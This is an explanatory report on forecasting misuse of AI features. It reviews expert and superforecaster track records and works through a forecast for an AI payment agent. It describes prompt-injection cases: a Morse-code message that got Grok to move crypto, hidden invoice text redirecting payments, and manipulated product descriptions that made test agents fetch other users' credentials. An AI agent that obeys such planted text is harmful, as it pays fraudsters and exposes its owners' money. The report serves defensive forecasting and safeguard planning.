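Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individuals failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and none that it beat the trend rule.

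The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen. Forecasts of misuse have the same difficulty. For example, most software flaws aren't attacked, so a forecast of "no attack" is usually right.

A biosecurity panel made an even more serious error about timing. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports forecasts from 46 specialists and 22 top forecasters. Most thought AI would not match a leading team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had matched such a team by April 2025.

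The panel's higher estimate of epidemic risk, 1.5% a year, assumed that AI had reached that level on the test. AI had already reached it when the study came out, so 1.5% was the relevant estimate, although nobody on the panel had changed their mind. The panel also considered a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Its median estimate there was 1.25%, falling to 0.4% if AI companies blocked jailbreaks and suppliers of synthetic DNA had to screen their customers and orders.

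Specialists may overestimate the risk of misuse. In a project that Gary Ackerman reported in 2014, futurists and biosecurity experts estimated the chances of biological attacks by various groups from 2013 to 2022. This is one of the few misuse forecasts whose period has ended. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes such track records as "scant" evidence for trusting superforecasters over specialists, and reports signs of excessive pessimism among people who predict high risks.

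Fears about GPT-2 and the 2024 elections were also premature or exaggerated. A forecaster who underestimates AI and overestimates people's readiness to abuse it may still get a date roughly right because the two errors partly cancel out, but that luck would not help them forecast misuse of the next feature.

### What experts expect now

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced LEAP, a panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy who make forecasts every month. The LEAP survey of 19 May to 10 June 2026 asked how much money victims would tell the FBI they had lost to cyber-enabled crime. Reported losses were nearly $21 billion in 2025, up from $10.3 billion in 2022.

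The last row of the table is not a LEAP forecast. It extends the average growth from 2022 to 2025, about 27% a year.

| | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert, slow AI progress | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
| Median expert, rapid AI progress | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |
| Growth of 2022–2025 continues | $27 billion | $43 billion | $87 billion |

In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. Even in the rapid scenario, the experts' median forecast of losses for 2031 is below the simple trend, though they gave a one-in-four chance of losses of $93 billion or more. They may be right that growth will slow, since few trends continue at 27% a year for long. But the tournament's participants did no better than a similar simple rule,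 which is some reason to take the trend seriously.

The experts estimate that faster AI progress would add $24 billion in 2031, which is the difference between the two scenarios. Nobody will be able to check this estimate directly, because at most one of the scenarios can happen.

The FBI's total is also an imperfect measure of AI abuse, because the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) relies on complaints from the public. These include frauds that didn't involve AI and leave out frauds that victims didn't report.

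LEAP also asked how likely it is that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert gave it 62% and the median superforecaster 70%, compared with 35% for the public. These forecasts cover accidents as well as misuse. The causes participants mentioned most often included AI errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks. They mentioned deliberate use of AI as a weapon less often.

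Other experts think great harm could come much sooner. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts, conducted in late 2025. The panel put the chance of catastrophic harm from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks by late 2030 at 21.0%, or 12% if governments and companies adopted practical safeguards. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Weapons and cyberattacks were also the most common choice when members named their three greatest concerns, at 26.8%.

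| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm by late 2030, without new safeguards |
|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% |

These are the five risks with the highest average severity. Only one of them, weapons and cyberattacks, consists purely of deliberate abuse. "False or misleading information", for example, includes falsehoods that AI systems spread inadvertently.

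The panel gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe to 18 of the 24 risks it considered. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85% or more. Saeri and colleagues warn against that calculation because they did not ask the panel for a combined probability and the catastrophes are probably connected. They also describe the panel's estimates as beliefs rather than "calibrated real-world frequencies".

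The Delphi estimates look high beside LEAP's, since LEAP's event needed only 50 deaths and had 25 years to occur. Part of the difference comes from definitions, because the Delphi study also counted intangible harm, such as the collapse of democracy. Its members also estimated probabilities only for risks in their own field, and experts who choose to work on a risk may consider it larger than others do.

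In *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense*, Koch (2026) forecasts crime involving AI agents over three periods. He expects more convincing phishing and faster use of published software flaws within six months. Between six and 18 months, he expects partly automated reconnaissance and attacks on companies' own agents. After 18 to 36 months, he expects criminals to sell packages that let more attackers run multi-step campaigns.

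Koch's paper is useful as a list of kinds of misuse, but it gives no probabilities and doesn't define what would make a forecast correct. "More convincing" phishing, for example, is almost certain to appear. The dates are also doubtful, because attackers had already targeted agents and their owners through ClawHub and Cline in January and February 2026. Koch may have meant that such attacks would become common, but without a number, no one can tell whether that forecast comes true.

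### Can AI forecast better than people?

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on general questions. In October 2025, superforecasters still led on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's ongoing comparison, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for GPT-4.5, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. Several systems probably caught up during 2026. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that one of them was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction websites.

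Even superforecasters had expected this to take longer. In a LEAP survey published in February 2026, their median forecast was that AI would beat them on ForecastBench by 2028. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objected that the survey's full report differed greatly from its summary. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer.

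Success on ForecastBench doesn't show that AI can predict the abuse of a new feature. Many of its questions involve extending a long data series, such as share prices, and a new feature has no such series. AI's main advantage may be that it can answer hundreds of small questions about abuse at little cost and update the answers every day. It could build the long record of forecasts that RAND's single question couldn't provide.

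That record would still depend on people finding out what happened. Swift Centre's *UK Ransomware forecasts* attributes the wide ranges in its forecasters' estimates of attacks up to August 2025 to ambiguous reporting and a lack of baseline data. An AI forecaster would face the same problems, and if victims kept an attack quiet, a wrong forecast of "no attack" would be scored as correct.

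## How would one forecast abuse of a new agent feature?

Suppose a company's AI agent gains the ability to make payments. Past launches and some assumed adjustments give about a 14% chance of documented large-scale abuse in the first 90 days. Other defensible assumptions give anything from 2% to 50%, so a forecaster should publish the assumptions along with the number.

Companies are launching such features now. Visa announced a new version of Visa CLI, its wallet for AI agents, on 22 November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026). A month earlier, Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production and expected that number to double within months, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026).

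### Writing the question

The forecast needs a question that two people would independently answer the same way afterwards: "Will reliable sources show, within 180 days of release, that people abused this feature on a large scale during its first 90 days?" The extra 90 days allow for delays in publication.

The forecaster should also settle the likely disputes in advance:

- A person counts as targeted if an attacker's instructions reached that person's agent, even if the agent refused to pay.
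- Agents' own mistakes and researchers' tests don't count.
- Reliable sources include courts, regulators, the company itself and security companies that publish their evidence.

A theft from May 2026 shows why the forecasting question has to state its threshold. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) describes how an attacker on X sent Grok a message in Morse code. Grok and a trading bot called Bankrbot then transferred cryptocurrency worth $150,000 to $200,000 out of a wallet. This was abuse of an agent that could make payments, but it had only one known victim, so it was far from large-scale.

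Abuse that stays secret counts as a "no", so the forecast is the chance of documented abuse, which is lower than the chance of any abuse. A company with its own complaint records could ask a stricter question.

### Choosing a base rate

None of the sixteen dated features in the earlier calculation is a payment product, so the forecaster has to choose the nearest group. Fifteen of the sixteen have usable data on large-scale abuse:

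| Comparison group | Documented large-scale abuse within 90 days | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All fifteen features | 2 | 13% |
| The eight released since 2018 | 2 | 25% |
| The five app stores, code registries and skill marketplaces | 1 | 20% |
| All fifteen, plus 40 forgotten harmless launches (assumed) | 2 of 55 | 4% |

The two cases are Grok's image editing and ClawHub. Abuse of Stable Diffusion or ElevenLabs may also have become large-scale within 90 days, but nobody had a usable count by day 180, so the question would have resolved as "no" for both. Measuring from Claude Code's full release instead of its preview would probably add a third case, because Anthropic disclosed the extortion campaign 97 days after the full release.

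A search of Visa's AI partners would give a better comparison group, but nobody seems to have published one. Some of the services may also be too new or have too few users for us to learn much from them.

The forecast below starts from an assumed base rate of 10%, which lies between the table's extremes.

### Adjusting for barriers, profit and safeguards

A forecaster can adjust a base rate by asking how much more often a piece of evidence appears for features that criminals later abuse than for features they don't. Suppose criminals abuse 30 of 100 new features, and a warning sign appears for 60% of those 30 and 20% of the other 70. The sign then appears for 18 abused features and 14 others. A feature with the sign has an 18 ÷ (18 + 14), or 56%, chance of abuse, compared with the base rate of 30%.

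The same calculation is shorter with odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

**New odds = old odds × likelihood ratio**

The likelihood ratio here is 60% ÷ 20%, or 3. Odds of 30 to 70 become 90 to 70, which is again 56%.

For the payment agent, all the likelihood ratios are assumed, because nobody has measured them:

| Step | Reason | Assumed ratio | Odds | Probability |
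|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Past launches | – | 0.111 | 10% |
| Barriers | An attacker only has to put text where the agent will read it, but also needs an account to receive the money | 1.5 | 0.167 | 14% |
| Profit | A successful attack produces money directly | 2 | 0.333 | 25% |
| Safeguards | The owner must approve each new recipient, and payments have a limit | 0.5 | 0.167 | 14% |

Multiplying the ratios assumes that each adds separate information. Low barriers and high profits often occur together, so using a separate ratio for each may count the same fact twice. If their combined ratio should be 2 instead of 3, the final probability is 10%.

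The result depends heavily on the base rate and the safeguards:

| Base rate | Strong safeguards (ratio 1/6) | Safeguards as assumed (1/2) | No useful safeguards (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| 10% | 5% | 14% | 25% |
| 25% | 14% | 33% | 50% |

### What can a company learn before launch?

In a structured abuse analysis, a team goes through a feature part by part and asks how somebody could turn each part against its users. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) provides a framework for this. The team traces the harmful use of an AI system to the initial harm and then to its wider impact, and looks for ways to avoid the use, defend against the harm or remedy the impact.

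*AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, describes a hypothetical small business that lets an agent pay routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden text that tells the agent to use new bank details, and the agent pays. Banks could help avoid the fraud by making it harder to open accounts for stolen money. The company could defend against it by having the owner confirm any change of bank details, and a refund could remedy the loss.

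*Beyond the Mandate* (2026) similarly analyzes AP2, Google's protocol for purchases by agents. It examines the protocol's five roles, such as the merchant's payment processor, and treats any role where a language model handles communication as a possible point of attack. The researchers turned their findings into a scanner for developers.

No one seems to have measured how many later abuses such analyses foresee. Anderljung and Hazell warn that assessments before release won't be comprehensive because misuse can be hard to foresee. One prediction has come partly true. In November 2025, Visa's *Agentic Commerce* warned that criminals would build fake shops to deceive shopping agents. According to RUSI, a scam-checking service reported in June 2026 that ChatGPT's shopping answers included copycat websites of the shoe brand Russell & Bromley. But ChatGPT only recommended the shops, and the fraudsters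 may have built them to catch people using ordinary search engines.

Outside testing gives more exact results. *Whispers of Wealth*, a January 2026 test of AP2, identified the basic weakness, which is that the protocol's digital signatures protect what the agent buys but not how it decides. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, still exploited this weakness in September by hiding manipulative text in product descriptions. In 90% of trials the agent fetched another user's payment credentials, and in 56% it filled a cart with something other than what the user had seen. A third attack worked in 73.3% of trials. They tested sample agents running on small models, so a commercial product might do better.

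A public contest produced much lower figures. In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) offered $6,500 in prizes to people who could get a simulated bank's agent to make forbidden payments. They made 4,371 attempts, 97.7% of them in the launch week. Uchibeke then replayed the attempts against 14 AI models. At the three levels where the agent was allowed to pay only approved recipients, it paid somebody else in 140 of 76,842 trials, or 0.2%. When a simple program first checked each payment against the list of approved recipients, this happened in none of 69,297 trials.

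Much of the gap between 0.2% and 90% is probably because the contest included many clumsy attempts, whereas Louck and colleagues used a few carefully designed attacks. Two of the contest's 790 relevant sessions produced half of the forbidden payments, so a low average offers little reassurance if one skilled attacker can reuse a good method. Uchibeke's own company develops the payment check. A list of approved recipients also helps less with a shopping agent, which must be able to pay shops its owner has never used.

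A failed test should barely change the forecast if almost every agent fails one. Suppose 90% of the features that criminals later abuse fail external testing, but so do 80% of the others. The likelihood ratio is 1.1, so failure raises the forecast from 14% to 16%. Passing the test would lower it from 14% to 8%.

### What can it learn after launch?

**Decoy systems**, or honeypots, are fake systems that nobody has a legitimate reason to contact. In *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) ran four decoys that imitated Ollama, a program for running open-weight models. In 84 days the decoys recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 internet addresses. Most were automated scans, but some were attacks, including attempts to install cryptocurrency-mining software. An earlier study that Elzer and colleagues cite recorded 16,682 attack requests in 20 days.

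Decoys can therefore detect interest within weeks, but the number of requests is a poor measure of the number of attackers. One address sent 63,690 requests, more than a fifth of the total. For a payment agent, the equivalent decoy would be a fake customer whose agent reads email, visits shops and holds a small, closely watched balance. None of these studies tested such a decoy.

Decoys can also show which AI models attackers are using. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, built decoys that ask an attacking agent for a short piece of writing before handing over fake passwords. They used the agent's answers and the name it gave to identify its underlying model from a set of 15, and were right about 90% of the time. But attackers can learn to avoid decoys. In another test cited in the paper, an attacking agent recognised 97% of decoys when its instructions listed the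 typical clues, compared with 19% without the list.

**Forum monitoring** has a weaker record. In November 2025, Visa reported that underground posts mentioning "AI Agent" had risen by more than 450% in six months. Visa didn't give the number of posts, so the rise could have been from 10 to about 55. Its *Spring 2026 Biannual Threats Report* (2026), which covers the second half of 2025, describes four major changes in fraud, none of them attacks on shopping agents. The report is a short edition for executives, so it may have left out smaller problems.

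Visa's next report, on the first half of 2026, describes growing misuse of agents, according to *AI automates attacks against third-party payment providers* (2026), an article in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman. But the agents it describes are the criminals' own tools. A keyword count can't distinguish people who want to use agents from people who want to rob the agents' owners. The article also reports a 62% rise in "third-party agent incidents", but those "agents" are payment companies.

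**Account data** cover every customer, so they should be the best source, but false alarms are a problem. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) checked agents' activity logs against fixed rules, such as a list of permitted recipients. The software detected a violation in 63.6% of the test runs that contained one, and in 79.8% when the agents kept better records. The false alarm rates were 6.7% and 7.4%, respectively. The violations included agents' own errors as well as abuse.

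Suppose a company applied the better version to a million payment sessions, and attackers had manipulated 100 of them. At the same rates, the software would catch 80 of these and raise about 74,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 900 would be real. The company would have to look for patterns across accounts, such as hundreds of agents suddenly paying the same new recipient.

Payment networks already forecast familiar frauds, such as criminals guessing card details by trying huge numbers of combinations. These attempts rose by 35% in a year while the resulting losses fell by 21.4%, according to Visa's figures in The New Statesman. Visa has years of data on this fraud, but a company launching a new agent feature starts with none.

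Monitoring can change the forecast considerably. Suppose that decoys and account data give a warning sign by day 30 in half of the launches that will have large-scale abuse by day 90, and in 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 launches like the payment agent, 143 will have large-scale abuse. The sign will appear in 71 of those and in 86 of the other 857. The probability of large-scale abuse therefore rises from 14% to 45% if the sign appears, and falls to 8% if it doesn't.

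### Would these methods have predicted the attack on ClawHub?

A backtest applies a method to a past case using only what people knew at the time. For ClawHub, the cut-off is 3 January 2026, just before it opened. The right answer was "yes", because abuse became large-scale within about a month.

| Method | What it offered by 3 January 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate, all dated features | No documented large-scale abuse within 90 days in 13 launches | 7% |
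| Base rate, app stores and code registries | None in 4 launches | 17% |
| Base rates plus abuse analysis | A clear route to abuse | 18–38% |
| Capability tests | Scores on hacking tasks, which the attackers didn't need | No change |
| Expert and crowd forecasts | No known question about skill marketplaces | None |
| Forum monitoring | More posts about AI agents in general | Little change |
| Decoys and account data | Nothing, because ClawHub wasn't open | None |

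The base rates leave out Grok because researchers published their counts of its images only later in January. When no past launch had the outcome, a common correction adds one imaginary launch with abuse and one without, to keep the forecast above zero. That gives 1 in 15 (7%) for all features and 1 in 6 (17%) for the stores and registries.

An abuse analysis could have raised these forecasts. Code registries had already suffered similar attacks, criminals could rent the malware they needed, many OpenClaw users had given the agent access to their accounts, and Cato Networks had just demonstrated that a skill could deliver ransomware. If we give this evidence a likelihood ratio of 3, the forecasts rise to 18% and 38%.

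But that ratio comes from someone who knows what happened, and plenty of evidence pointed the other way:

- npm had gone years without a recorded attack, although it was just as open.
- Skills had existed since October 2025 with no recorded abuse.
- ClawHub had no users yet, and nobody knew how many it would attract.
- Cato's attack was only a demonstration, and similar fears about GPT-2 had come to nothing for years.
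- The guide that invited anyone to publish on ClawHub didn't appear until 6 January, so an analyst would have had to guess that publishing would be open.

Even the highest forecast, 38%, would have had a Brier score of 0.39, worse than a forecast of 50%. One case can't show that the methods are bad, since events with a 38% chance happen often. A fairer test would cover many launches, including harmless ones, and the people who choose the ratios shouldn't know the outcomes. A language model could also choose the ratios if its training data ended before the launches and it had no access to the web.

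Monitoring after the opening would have worked much better. A scanner that detected the fake installation instructions in the first 28 malicious skills could have raised the forecast to near certainty a week before the total passed 1,000.

### Is the warning early enough, and worth the false alarms?

A warning is useful only if it arrives before the defenders' deadline. For ClawHub, Cato's demonstration came five to nine weeks before large-scale abuse, and the first malicious skill came nine days before it. Past companies differed greatly in how long they needed:

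| Safeguard | Time needed |
|---|---|
| ElevenLabs limits voice cloning to paying customers | Days after the first reports |
| X announces a ban on undressing real people with Grok | Two weeks after the surge began |
| Stability AI releases a model trained on filtered images | Three months after Stable Diffusion's release |
| Google announces automatic scanning of Android apps | 11 months after DroidDream |

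These times include any delay in deciding to act, so the technical work may have been quicker. Still, nine days is enough to limit who can use a feature but hardly enough to redesign it. A payment company should therefore have emergency measures ready at launch, such as a lower spending limit or a switch that stops payments to new recipients. It has to decide on slower changes, such as a new approval system, using the forecast it made before launch, when it had the least evidence.

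Whether to act also depends on the costs. A safeguard is worth its price if the probability of abuse exceeds:

**Cost of the safeguard ÷ (loss from abuse × share of the loss that the safeguard prevents)**

Suppose that large-scale abuse would cost $5 million, and that a two-week delay to add a payment check would cost $400,000 and prevent 80% of the loss, or $4 million. The delay is worthwhile if the probability of abuse is above $400,000 ÷ $4 million, or 10%, so a forecast of 14% justifies it. If abuse would cost only $2 million, the threshold rises to 25%, and with the same forecast the company should launch on time.

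At a forecast of 14%, six out of seven such delays will be unnecessary. Delaying is still cheaper under these assumptions, because seven delays cost $2.8 million and prevent an average of $4 million in losses. The comparison should also account for honest customers who lose a useful feature to a false alarm, a trade-off that Anderljung and Hazell stress for all restrictions on AI.

The company may not bear the whole loss from missed abuse. RUSI explains that British law requires banks to refund payments a customer didn't authorise, and usually also payments a fraudster tricked a person into making. It is unclear whether either rule applies when a fraudster tricks an agent. If customers or banks bore $4 million of the $5 million loss, the company's own threshold would rise from 10% to 50%. It would then have no financial reason to delay at 14%, even though the delay would still save more overall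 than it cost.
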